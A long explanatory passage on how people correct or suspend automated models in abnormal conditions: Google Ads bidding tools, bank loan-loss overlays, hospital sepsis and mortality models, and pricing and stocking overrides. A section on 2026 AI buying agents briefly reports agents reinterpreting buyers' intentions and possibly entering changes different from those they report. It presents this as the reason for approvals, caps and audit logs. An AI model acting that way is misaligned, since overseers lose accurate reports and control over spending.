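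Seasonality adjustments exist because the bidding software's predictions can lag when performance changes quickly. A two-day sale may end before the software has recorded enough new purchases to raise its bids. It may then bid too much in the quiet week that follows, because it has just learned from the sale. With a seasonality adjustment, bidding returns to normal as soon as the event ends, so the advertiser does not need to enter a matching decrease.

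Google's *About seasonality adjustments* recommends the tool for events of one to seven days and warns that it may work less well for periods of more than 14 days. It also advises using the tool only for major changes, because Smart Bidding already allows for ordinary seasonal events. An advertiser who enters a 50% rise for a holiday already included in the software's prediction may count part of the rise twice. If the software had already raised its prediction by 15% and the adjustment multiplied that figure, an $0.80 bid would become $1.38 instead of $1.20.

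These limits left advertisers without a suitable tool when the pandemic began. Search Engine Land's *Why you shouldn’t use Google Ads’ seasonality adjustments for COVID-19 fluctuations* pointed out that the outbreak was not a short event and suggested changing the target or the budget instead.

Changing the target works because the software multiplies it by the predicted conversion rate to set the bid. Suppose conversion falls from 4% to 2% and the software still predicts 4%. Halving the target from $20 to $10 cuts the bid to $0.40, and each sale costs $20 again. The operator must then reverse the correction as the predicted rate falls. Once the software predicts 2%, a target of $10 produces a bid of only $0.20, half of what the click is worth, and the advertiser starts losing auctions that it should win. Cutting the budget is simpler and limits the total loss, but the software still pays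 too much for each click.

### Data exclusions

The other tool, the data exclusion, removes faulty conversion records from the data that the bidding system uses. Google introduced it in January 2021, too late for the first months of the pandemic. It is mainly for tracking failures. Shops put code called a tag on their websites to report each sale. *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (Shah, 2021) describes a case in which tracking breaks and under-reports sales for three days.

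If 4% of clicks still lead to a sale but the tag records only half of those sales, the software calculates a rate of 2%. As its predicted rate falls towards 2%, the bidding formula lowers the bid towards $0.40, and the shop loses customers even though they are as likely to buy as before. Excluding the affected clicks stops the system from treating the missing sales as evidence of weak demand.

An exclusion applies to clicks, so the advertiser has to allow for the time between a click and a sale. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* gives an example in which uploads of sales data fail from 15 to 18 October and shoppers take up to five days to buy. Someone who clicked on 10 October might have bought on 15 October, and the system would have recorded that click as not leading to a sale, so the exclusion should run from 10 to 18 October. Google recommends covering at least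 90% of the affected clicks.

If a firm excludes past dates, performance should begin to settle after a few days. If the fault affected a week or more of clicks, performance may continue to fluctuate for one or two conversion cycles (a cycle is the usual time from click to sale). An exclusion set in advance, for example for planned maintenance, usually takes effect within a day.

During the wait, bids and spending may drop briefly. Google's *About data exclusions* suggests that an advertiser with a target for revenue per advertising dollar can lower that target to raise bids, then restore it once the exclusion takes full effect. If the advertiser restores it late, it will overspend, so using an exclusion this way adds a second manual change that someone has to remember to undo.

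The exclusion should stay in place even if the advertiser later recovers the correct sales figures, because Google warns that removing it can cause further fluctuations. Google generally advises against adding the recovered figures to the account, since this can directly affect bidding. An advertiser that needs them for its reports should wait at least five days after applying the exclusion before adding them. Google also discourages frequent or prolonged use of exclusions, because each one leaves the system with less data.

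### Wrong data and unusual data

Google said in an earlier version of its guidance that data exclusions are for tracking problems, not for irregular periods such as promotions. It recommended a seasonality adjustment for large changes that the advertiser can foresee.

Unusual but accurate data may be the best available evidence about present conditions. Suppose a travel company's conversion rate falls from 4% to 1% in the first week of a lockdown. If an operator excludes that week as abnormal, the software keeps predicting 4% and pays four times what clicks are worth. If a broken tracking tag caused the fall, excluding the week is correct, because people are still buying holidays and only the records are wrong.

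Walmart removed freak snowstorms from its sales records even though the shovel sales were real. This does not contradict the rule, because Walmart was planning for the following winter, whereas a bidding system must estimate what a click is worth this week.

Website outages are a borderline case because the shop's conversion rate does fall to zero, yet Google lists outages among the reasons for an exclusion. Data from an outage is little help in predicting what shoppers will do once the site works again. An operator therefore has to judge both whether the record is accurate and whether the cause will continue. Judging whether it will continue often depends on private information, such as when the engineers expect to finish the repair.

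### What a wrong forecast costs

A seasonality adjustment can be expensive if the forecast behind it is wrong. When a bidder pays its bid and the software does not otherwise react during the event, the cost is easy to calculate:

cost per sale = target × (1 + forecast rise) ÷ (1 + actual rise)

The shop with a $20 target and a 4% conversion rate forecasts that the rate will rise by 50% during a sale. The predicted rate becomes 6%, so the bid rises from $0.80 to $1.20. If the forecast is right, the shop still pays $20 in advertising per order. If the conversion rate rises by only 10%, to 4.4%, it pays $1.20 ÷ 0.044, or about $27, per order.

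Doing nothing also has a cost when the rise is real. At the old bid of $0.80 and a true rate of 6%, each sale costs only $13.33, which looks like a success on a report. But the shop could bid $1.20 per click and still meet its target, and at $0.80 it loses auctions to rivals who bid more. Suppose that a bid of $0.80 wins 1,000 clicks during the event, a bid of $1.20 wins 2,000, and the shop earns $30 on each sale before paying for advertising.

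| Actual rise in conversion | Bid | Clicks | Sales | Cost per sale | Profit after advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.80 (no adjustment) | 1,000 | 60 | $13.33 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $1.20 (adjusted) | 2,000 | 120 | $20.00 | $1,200 |
| 10% | $0.80 (no adjustment) | 1,000 | 44 | $18.18 | $520 |
| 10% | $1.20 (adjusted) | 2,000 | 88 | $27.27 | $240 |

If the 50% rise happens, the shop loses 60 sales and $200 in profit by leaving the bid alone. If the rise is only 10%, the adjustment costs it $280. If the shop thought these were the only two possibilities, it would need to be almost 60% sure of the larger rise for the adjustment to be worthwhile.

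A correction can reduce profit even when the forecast is right and the average cost per sale is on target. The higher bid raises the price of all 2,000 clicks, including the 1,000 that the shop would have won anyway, so the 60 extra sales cost $1,600, or about $27 each. A shop that earned $25 per sale would make $700 without the adjustment and $600 with it, despite meeting its $20 target exactly.

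### Do these corrections pay?

The largest body of evidence on seasonality adjustments comes from shopping holidays. In *Do Seasonality Adjustments Actually Help During BFCM?*, Vallaeys compared advertisers who used them around Black Friday and Cyber Monday with those who did not. The data covered 4,292 accounts in 2022, 5,114 in 2023 and 5,886 in 2024. Each change below is relative to a week earlier in November, and return means revenue per dollar of advertising.

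| Year | Adjustment | Price per click | Return | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No | +17% | −2% | +25.0% |
| 2022 | Yes | +36.7% | −17% | +50.5% |
| 2023 | No | +16% | −1.5% | +30.3% |
| 2023 | Yes | +32% | −10% | +52.8% |
| 2024 | No | +17% | +5.7% | +33.8% |
| 2024 | Yes | +34% | −15.7% | +39.9% |

Without adjustments, the software raised its bids for the holiday, and the return stayed roughly steady or improved. Advertisers who made adjustments saw revenue grow more, but their click prices rose about twice as much. Vallaeys concludes that for holidays the software already accounts for, adjustments often do more harm than good, unless the advertiser wants volume at almost any cost.

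Spending, calculated as revenue divided by return, also supports this reading. In 2022, it grew by about 28% without adjustments and 81% with them. If the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, each extra advertising dollar brought in about 47% as much revenue as a dollar in the earlier week. The figure was about 60% in 2023 and 15% in 2024. At those rates, many retailers would lose money on the extra sales.

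The two groups may have differed, because advertisers chose whether to adjust. Those who did may have been clearing old stock at low prices or accepting a poor return to gain market share. Optmyzr, which Vallaeys runs, also sells software for monitoring bids, which the article recommends as an alternative to predicting conversion rates. The figures are a good reason not to adjust for Black Friday by habit, but they cannot show what the same advertisers would have earned without adjusting.

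The study also provides little evidence about abnormal conditions, because Black Friday comes every year and the bidding system has many records of it. Vallaeys still recommends adjustments for events that Google cannot foresee, such as a surprise clearance or a sale for email subscribers only. These events are closer to the cases in which an operator has private information, but the study does not test them separately.

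The evidence for data exclusions is thinner. In Rooijmans's *Saving ROAS with Data Exclusions*, an advertising consultant credits them with saving a client's account from a dramatic drop in return on ad spend. This is one practitioner's judgement about one account, and the return might have recovered without the exclusion once tracking worked again.

*Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled test of an automatic correction for the advertising system of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao held 33 promotions in 2022, which took up about half the year. During one of the large ones, the usual model predicted only a third of the sales that clicks produced. Methods that allow for late purchases did not solve the problem, because they assumed a stable pattern of delay between click and purchase,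 and that pattern did not hold during promotions.

To correct the model, the team briefly retrained it on the two past days most like the current one. Sales from those days were already recorded, so the team didn't have to wait for outcomes. The software compared days by their recent conversion rates and by the share of ads shown for products such as cosmetics, then corrected for differences in the overall rate. It used data from the first ten hours of the day, and the new model was ready at about 11 a.m. In a test on records of a September promotion, the usual model predicted 47% of the actual sales and the retrained model predicted 99%. Adding only a label that marked the day as a promotion raised the usual model's figure to 48%.

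During Alibaba's Double 11 sale in 2022, the researchers ran the corrected and uncorrected models side by side on live traffic. The corrected model raised revenue per thousand ads shown by 9%, the conversion rate by 16% and advertisers' return by 11%. This is strong evidence that correcting a bidding model during a sale can improve results, but weaker evidence for correction by hand, because the comparison was with an uncorrected model and no operator entered a forecast.

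The results also show why a single percentage adjustment can be too crude. On one day of the Double 11 period, the usual model predicted about 14% of the actual conversion rate for women's clothing but only 5% for sports shoes. Multiplying every prediction by seven would have made the women's clothing prediction almost exactly right but left the sports shoes prediction at 38% of the actual rate. An operator could adjust each campaign separately, but would need a separate forecast for each.

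Newer models may leave less for operators to correct. *Cheaper is Better* (2026) includes the size of a discount in its prediction of conversion and corrects for how discounts vary between promotion periods. Such a model can respond to a planned sale without an adjustment from the advertiser. It still needs past discounts to learn from, just as Alibaba's method needs a similar day in its records, and neither would have had an earlier lockdown to draw on in March 2020.

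Apparently no one has published a controlled test of either of Google's tools, or of the corrections that Nozzle and Phrasee made in 2020. An advertiser could run one by randomly dividing similar campaigns into two groups before an event, adjusting one group, and comparing the groups' profit after advertising costs. This would be harder to arrange for a sudden crisis, because the advertiser would have to prepare the test without knowing which adjustments the crisis would require.

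### Buyers and buying agents in 2026

By 2026, agencies were also using AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can read a campaign's results, propose a new budget and enter the change in the buying platform. It takes over some of the operator's work, while the older bidding software still sets individual bids.

Agencies mostly require a person to approve automated actions that involve money. Digiday (2026) reported in May that a person at OMD must approve an AI agent's changes to a campaign. In October, Lauren Wetzel of WPP Media told Digiday, in *As agencies push agentic media future*, that agents may analyse and evaluate advertising space, but actions with a financial effect require explicit controls, approval thresholds and an accountable person. David Dworin of the advertising technology company Freewheel said that most such systems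 either have a person approve everything or rely on specific controls to prevent problems.

Advertising firms usually control automated bidding with spending caps. At one industry event, the head of analytics at the agency KSM Media acknowledged a fear that an agent might spend a quarter's budget in a weekend, according to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*. The drug company Bayer uses caps because its automated tools favoured data providers with a long record of results. The tools were pursuing past performance correctly, but they gave too little money to new partners that the company wanted to test. An attendee at the same event complained that agents reinterpret a buyer's intentions over time, which is an argument for placing the cap in the buying platform, where the agent cannot change it.

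Other controls apply after an agent has acted. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* reports that the agency Rise has been testing agents with a supermarket client since June 2026, using a log that records the time and details of every change and shows when an agent exceeds its limits. Staff can use the log to reconstruct a mistake, but the money may already have been spent.

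Agencies vary widely in how much they use AI agents. Butler/Till put only a low single-digit percentage of its spending through them in August 2026, according to Digiday's *Why agentic media buying is becoming a client-by-client configuration job*. InterMedia, which mainly buys television advertising delivered over the internet, was using them for most of its auction-based campaigns by October. InterMedia's director of digital media, Sydney Brower, usually checks each change in the buying platform itself before approving it, according to AdExchanger's *How Does Agentic Buying Work In CTV?* This guards against an agent entering a different change from the one it reports, which a buyer who read only the agent's summary would miss.

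Buyers also have to check the ads, because Meta's automated tools have altered advertisers' products in them. They have to interpret the results as well. In AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?*, Jeff Eisenfeld of the agency Media by Mother said that a sudden jump in performance may mean that an ad worked very well or that the measurement system has a fault, and that an agent cannot determine which without the buyer's context. For example, a buyer should exclude the data after learning from the client that its website has been counting every jacket sale twice, but keep the data if sales rose because a film star wore the jacket on television.

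## How do banks and hospitals correct or suspend a model?

When banks doubt a model, they usually keep it running and add a recorded correction to its output. Hospitals sometimes switch a model off, partly because a nurse has to respond to an alert during the shift, whereas a bank has weeks to settle the figures in its quarterly accounts.

### Why loan-loss models misjudged 2020

A bank that lends money sets aside a provision, an amount deducted from profit to cover loans that borrowers may not repay. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, banks base the provision on expected credit loss. In its simplest form:

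expected credit loss = probability of default × share lost after a default × amount owed

Suppose a bank has lent £100 million to hotels and expects 2% of that lending to default within a year. If it expects to lose 40% of whatever defaults, its expected loss is £0.8 million. Under IFRS 9, a healthy loan is in Stage 1, and the bank must cover one year of expected losses on it. Once the risk of default has risen significantly, the loan moves to Stage 2, and the bank must cover expected losses over the loan's remaining life.

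Models estimate the probability of default from past links between defaults and measures such as unemployment and national output. In earlier recessions, people lost their jobs and then fell behind on their loans. In 2020 governments paid wages and supported firms, and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments, so unemployment and defaults stopped moving together. A model given the unemployment forecasts could predict many defaults that public support then prevented. This was a change in P(y|x), because the same unemployment rate now led to fewer defaults.

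Models could also be too optimistic. A closed hotel that was allowed to postpone its payments had no missed payments on record, so a model that relied on payment records would still rate it a sound borrower. Nobody had data on what such borrowers would do when the support ended.

### Adding to the model's answer

A post-model adjustment is a change a bank makes to a model's output to allow for a risk the model misses. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines the term to include overlays, overrides and any other change to the output. Like a manual correction, an adjustment can cover thousands of loans at once.

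In the hotel example, suppose the government closes hotels and the bank's staff judge that 10% of the lending will default, not 2%. The expected loss is then £4 million. The model's estimate is still £0.8 million, so the bank adds £3.2 million. A year later, the model receives the hotels' new accounts and raises its estimate of the default rate to 7%.

| Time | Model's default estimate | Model's expected loss | Adjustment | Provision |
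|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 2% | £0.8m | none | £0.8m |
| Hotels closed | 2% | £0.8m | +£3.2m | £4.0m |
| A year later | 7% | £2.8m | +£1.2m | £4.0m |

If the staff forgot to reduce the adjustment in the second year, they would count £2 million of risk twice and the provision would rise to £6 million. Adjustments can also be negative. A bank whose model predicted mass mortgage defaults in 2020 could subtract an amount to allow for wage support.

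The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, surveyed 51 of them in late 2022 and again a year later. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports that overlays made up roughly a quarter of provisions on performing loans (those in Stages 1 and 2). This share varied widely between banks and showed no visible downward trend from the end of 2020 to the end of 2023.

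Overlays continued to shrink on average in banks' 2025 results, according to Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks 2026* (2026). But d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) found that some euro-area banks still held top-level adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak. Both firms advise banks. Neither finding can be compared directly with the ECB's figure of one quarter, which is a share of provisions.

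### What supervisors require

The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A bank must record why it needs an adjustment, how staff should calculate it, and what would lead them to reduce or remove it. For important models, a senior body such as the risk committee approves the adjustment. An independent reviewer then checks the reasoning and the data, in more depth for larger adjustments. The model's owner is responsible for a plan to fix the weakness that made the adjustment necessary.

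Managers must see the model's results with and without the adjustment. A board that saw only the £4 million for hotels would not know that £3.2 million of it came from judgement.

The principles set no fixed expiry date for adjustments. Each bank sets its own triggers for rechecking and repairing a model after prolonged use of an adjustment. Without a fixed date, a bank does not have to remove an adjustment while the risk remains, but a bank with lax triggers can keep one for years. The bank must also consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean that the model is badly designed. If a model is seriously deficient, the bank should consider partly suspending it by restricting its use or prohibiting it for certain purposes.

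The ECB recommends overlays when a new risk has too little history to model, because forcing such a risk into a statistical model makes the model worse. But it expects banks to justify an overlay's size with scenarios or simulations of the affected borrowers. Between 12% and 21% of the banks, depending on the risk, relied on older models that capture new risks only through their effect on the wider economy. The ECB calls this too crude, since a trade war might bankrupt exporters without reducing national output.

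It also objects to banks adding a lump sum to the total provision without reconsidering which loans belong in Stage 2. In the hotel example, a bank that added £3.2 million but left the loans in Stage 1 would cover only the next year's losses, even though it had just judged the borrowers to be five times as risky. In the second survey, 49% of banks took at least some of their adjustments into account when assigning loans to stages, up from 43%. The other banks had lower provisions on average.

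About a third of banks relied excessively on subjective judgement, and 44% did not describe a clear division of tasks or a procedure for escalating problems. Risk departments often made the adjustments with little involvement from finance staff, who have long experience of valuing things that cannot be modelled.

Banks need a way to tell when a model needs adjustment. *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (Bailey, 2025), a letter from the British supervisor to banks' finance chiefs, recommends setting operating boundaries for each model, meaning the ranges of economic conditions in which the bank expects it to be reliable. A model built on years of low inflation, for instance, may fail when inflation is high. By comparing its economic forecasts with these boundaries, the bank can see that a model may be unreliable before any borrower defaults.

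Some banks had no such boundaries and no plans to introduce them. Bailey also reported that banks would need several years to meet the 2023 principles in full. In its next letter, in September 2026, the supervisor still found uneven progress in monitoring and redeveloping models, according to Mondaq's *Money Covered* (2026).

### Do adjustments become permanent or smooth profits?

Critics doubt that these corrections are temporary, since banks that made large adjustments for the pandemic were still making large ones three years later. Banks usually reply that they have no historical data on new risks, and the ECB largely accepts this. An energy shortage, inflation, war in Ukraine and higher interest rates followed the pandemic, and the ECB expects the lack of data to persist. It adds that pressure from supervisors to cover such risks may have kept overlays high.

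The total can also stay steady while the adjustments within it change considerably. If a bank removes £50 million for Covid-19 and adds £50 million for energy prices, the total is unchanged, but no single adjustment has become permanent. To judge whether adjustments have become permanent, we would need the age of each one, which the ECB's totals do not include. There is some evidence of removal in Britain, where Bailey observed that adjustments for borrowers struggling with higher costs had generally fallen. In some retail portfolios, they fell because the shock to incomes had by then reached most of the borrowers.

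The more serious accusation is that banks use adjustments to make their profits look steady. Suppose a bank would earn £500 million in a good year and £400 million in the bad year that follows. If it adds £50 million to its provisions in the good year and releases it in the bad one, it can report £450 million both times. A bank can raise or lower an adjustment based on judgement if it has a plausible explanation, whereas a model's estimate is hard to change on demand.

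The ECB examined banks' accounts for the end of 2023 for signs that they were using overlays to manage earnings. Banks with higher pre-provision profits relative to their loans also held larger overlays, while model-based provisions showed no such link. The ECB concluded that overlays are a potential tool for managing earnings as well as for forecasting losses.

This is a correlation across 51 banks at one date, and it does not show wrongdoing by any particular bank. Banks that lend to riskier customers earn more interest and need larger provisions, which could produce the same pattern innocently. The model-based provisions did not follow the pattern, which weakens that explanation, but overlays exist to cover risks that models miss. Following the same banks through good and bad years would be a better test.

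Banks may also make too few adjustments. The ECB argues that a bank's provisions tend to rise as it gathers more information about possible losses, and that this gives banks an incentive not to improve their methods. A supervisor that only pressed banks to remove adjustments would strengthen that incentive.

### Michigan's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product of the health software company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. It did so three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Some press accounts place the discovery of the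 problem months into the pandemic.

The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter co-written by the committee's chair, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients now had a fever because of a virus, so fever had become less useful for identifying bacterial infections.

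Wong and colleagues counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of the first Covid-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
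| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the healthier patients stayed away. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would still have reached 14%. The remaining increase, to 21%, came from 410 extra alerts a day, a rise of 43%.

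One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had already begun to climb, while the daily number of alerts was slightly lower than before. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have noticed the change a week later. The pattern was clearest in large hospitals and more mixed in small ones.

These figures support the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts, but they do not show whether the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave later needed intensive care or died. Many of the extra alerts may have been for people who were very ill. But even an accurate alert could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to it around bacterial sepsis.

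The committee might have raised the score needed to trigger an alert instead of suspending alerts. That would have reduced the number of alerts, but it would have removed true ones along with false ones if fever no longer distinguished bacterial sepsis from Covid-19. Suspension also seemed less risky than it might for other tools, since sepsis warning systems had not been shown to reliably improve patients' outcomes. Neither group of researchers reports what happened to patients with sepsis during the pause, or when the alerts returned.

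### A model that flagged too few patients

A failing model can also miss people it should flag. At the University of Pennsylvania, a model estimates which cancer patients are likely to die within 180 days, so that clinicians can talk to them in good time about the care they want. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, by Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, found that the average predicted risk fell from 13.2% to 11.0% during the pandemic. In New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022), researchers from the study explain that the model became 30% less likely to identify a patient who needed such a conversation, so if it had previously identified 50 of every 100 such patients, it would now identify 35.

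Missing information was probably the cause. Very ill people avoided hospitals in 2020, so their records showed fewer tests and visits, and a model trained before the pandemic could therefore rate them as healthier than they were. Patients it failed to identify risked unnecessary treatment and hospital stays, when earlier hospice care might have served them better.

Nurses at Michigan noticed the sepsis problem because it interrupted their work. The model at Pennsylvania flagged too few patients, which would not have interrupted anyone, and only a count across many patients could reveal the problem. Switching the model off would have been the wrong remedy because it would have removed the correct flags too. Asking clinicians to review patients with no recent tests might have been better than lowering the threshold for everyone, which would still favour patients with full records.

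The model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to score veterans for their risk of hospitalisation or death went wrong in the opposite direction. Parikh told HMP Global Learning Network that the share of its high-risk flags that proved correct had declined by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 additional false positives by 2021. The pandemic was not the only possible cause, so *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* measured the model's performance before the pandemic separately from its performance during the pandemic's first phase.

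### How hospitals watch their models

Finlayson and colleagues recommend dividing the work between a governance committee and the clinicians who use the model. The committee tracks the mix of patients and diagnoses, the model's accuracy, and changes in equipment or record-keeping software. Clinicians report when the model's predictions stop matching their judgement. The committee should make reporting easy and tell clinicians what happened to their reports, since people who hear nothing may stop reporting problems.

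A committee can also test a model before anyone relies on it by running it silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. In finance, American Express tested a new fraud model before release and found that the pandemic's spending patterns would have set off too many alerts, so it delayed the launch by nearly a year, according to New America.

Since the sepsis study, researchers at Michigan have urged hospitals to monitor the number of alerts as well as their accuracy. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. An upper limit that prompted a check when exceeded would have worked at Michigan without any data on outcomes. A hospital would also need a lower limit to catch a failure like Pennsylvania's, so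 that an unexplained fall in flags prompted a check.

### Making a correction that can be withdrawn

A correction is easier to withdraw if the original model keeps running. A bank's adjustment does not change the model, so the bank can remove the adjustment in one step, whereas removing a data exclusion from an advertising system can make the bids unstable again. A hospital can get the same benefit by hiding the alerts while still calculating the scores. Hidden alerts cannot influence treatment, so the hospital can fairly test whether the model has become reliable again by comparing the scores with later diagnoses.

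The condition for removing a correction should be one that staff can check, such as "until the hotels' 2021 accounts are in the model". "Until uncertainty falls" doesn't meet that standard, because there is always some uncertainty. If new data enters the model gradually, as in the hotel example, staff should reduce the correction gradually too.

Outcomes show whether a correction helped, though one result is rarely enough. Suppose the hotel loans lose £1.5 million in the first year. The model's £0.8 million was closer than the adjusted £4 million, but the adjustment may have been reasonable because it allowed for a severe outcome that did not occur. If adjusted figures are further from actual losses than unadjusted ones across many portfolios and several years, the staff's judgement is making the provisions worse. Bailey asks banks to monitor performance before and after adjustments, which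 makes this comparison possible.

Someone also needs a reason to check whether an adjustment or suspension is still necessary. Managers benefit from an adjustment that steadies profits, so the British rules call for an independent reviewer. Nobody complains about a suspended alert, so a hospital could leave it off long after the reason for suspending it has passed unless the committee sets a review date.

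## Do human overrides improve decisions?

An override improves a decision if it leads to a better result than the system's own output would have. Firms can check this easily for sales forecasts by comparing the original and changed figures with actual sales. It is harder to check for prices or bail decisions, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. Researchers have addressed this problem by having firms block some overrides at random, and by studying courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. Most of this evidence comes from normal conditions. The clearest exception comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania.

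### Correcting a faulty risk score

Staff at the Allegheny County hotline decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to "screen in", meaning to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with welfare services, courts and health services. One model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from the home, and another the chance of a further report. Staff see the highest score for any child in the family. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker who wants to reject it needs a supervisor's approval.

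For some time, a fault made the software read parts of these records as zero, so it displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the scores staff should have seen. In their sample of 11,802 referrals, most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. They left out reports the county must investigate by law, so staff had a choice in every case.

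Staff screened in 66% of the cases that the software showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the software had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these decisions. More than half of the underestimated cases that staff sent for investigation led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

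Staff were worse at dismissing false alarms. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families and, except at the highest scores, treated cases scored too high much like correctly scored ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that two features of the hotline helped. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records themselves, so they could see a family's actual history when the software had wrongly recorded it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so staff hired later might not do as well. The software displayed a score without its inputs, and the researchers are unsure whether showing them would have helped. Workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the records.

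The researchers could not vary any of these features, so the explanation is a plausible guess. The figures also don't prove that anyone recognised a wrong score. A worker who relied mainly on the call and the records would produce much the same pattern, because a family with a troubling history tends to have both alarming records and a high correct score. But staff did give the software some weight. After they began using it, they screened in 71% of the cases that warranted the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they screened in stayed at about 45%.

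The workers' experience still applied because the families and calls were normal even though the software was faulty. A pandemic that changed how families lived and who reported them could have made both the workers' experience and the software less reliable. Correcting individual cases also didn't fix the fault, so the software kept displaying wrong scores until someone found the cause.

### Overruling a price

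Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to choose a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. The algorithm forecasts demand at 15 discount levels and picks the one that should earn the most, within limits that prevent sudden changes. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then override the price. They can only lower it, and the discount they choose applies in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue in the period studied.

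Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, ran two experiments during ordinary trading. In each, they randomly chose which groups of similar products would keep managers' overrides and which would have them blocked. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of overrides that the firm's software predicted would do worst. The second lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries, without this restriction. The table shows how blocking affected products that managers had tried to override.

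| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: those predicted to be worst | about +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% rise was only a moderate gain in money. The percentage is large because products with these overrides earned little profit, and one half of them would have made a loss overall. When the second experiment blocked similar overrides, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. There is stronger evidence that some overrides are good, because blocking the better half cut profit by about a third.

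The software sorted the overrides by comparing the profit it predicted at the manager's price with the profit it predicted at its own. In a simplified example, a jacket costs the firm €40, and the software would charge €80 and predicts 100 sales, for a profit of €4,000. If a manager proposes €70 and the software predicts 130 sales, the predicted profit is €3,900, so the override appears to cost €100. If the manager instead proposes €50 and the software predicts 200 sales, the predicted profit is €2,000, so the override appears to cost €2,000. A manager who has noticed a change in fashion may well know something worth €100, but is less likely to know something worth €2,000.

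The ranking also identifies cases in which a guardrail limited the algorithm. If the rules allow only a small weekly price change, the software may forecast a better result from the manager's deeper cut. Huelden and colleagues believe such limits explain many of the profitable overrides, though they did not test this. Some of the unprofitable overrides probably came from using a single discount for all countries, because a cut that suits Germany may be wasted in Sweden. Prices varied more between countries after the firm blocked the overrides.

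A coat that fails to sell at the higher price may need a deeper price cut in March, which the two-week experiments ended too soon to record.

Managers sometimes set prices too high. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports an experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. They tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, and the chain lost sales and revenue. The losses were greatest in stores with less experienced managers or few competitors nearby.

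### Keeping the product or correcting the forecast

A car parts shop can stock only a fraction of existing parts, and a customer whose car has broken down will not wait for an order. One American retailer built software to identify slow-selling parts to remove from its stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether buyers' overrides of an automated system improved a retailer's profitability. The retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The 12-month trial predated the pandemic and covered more than 30,000 products. Following the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

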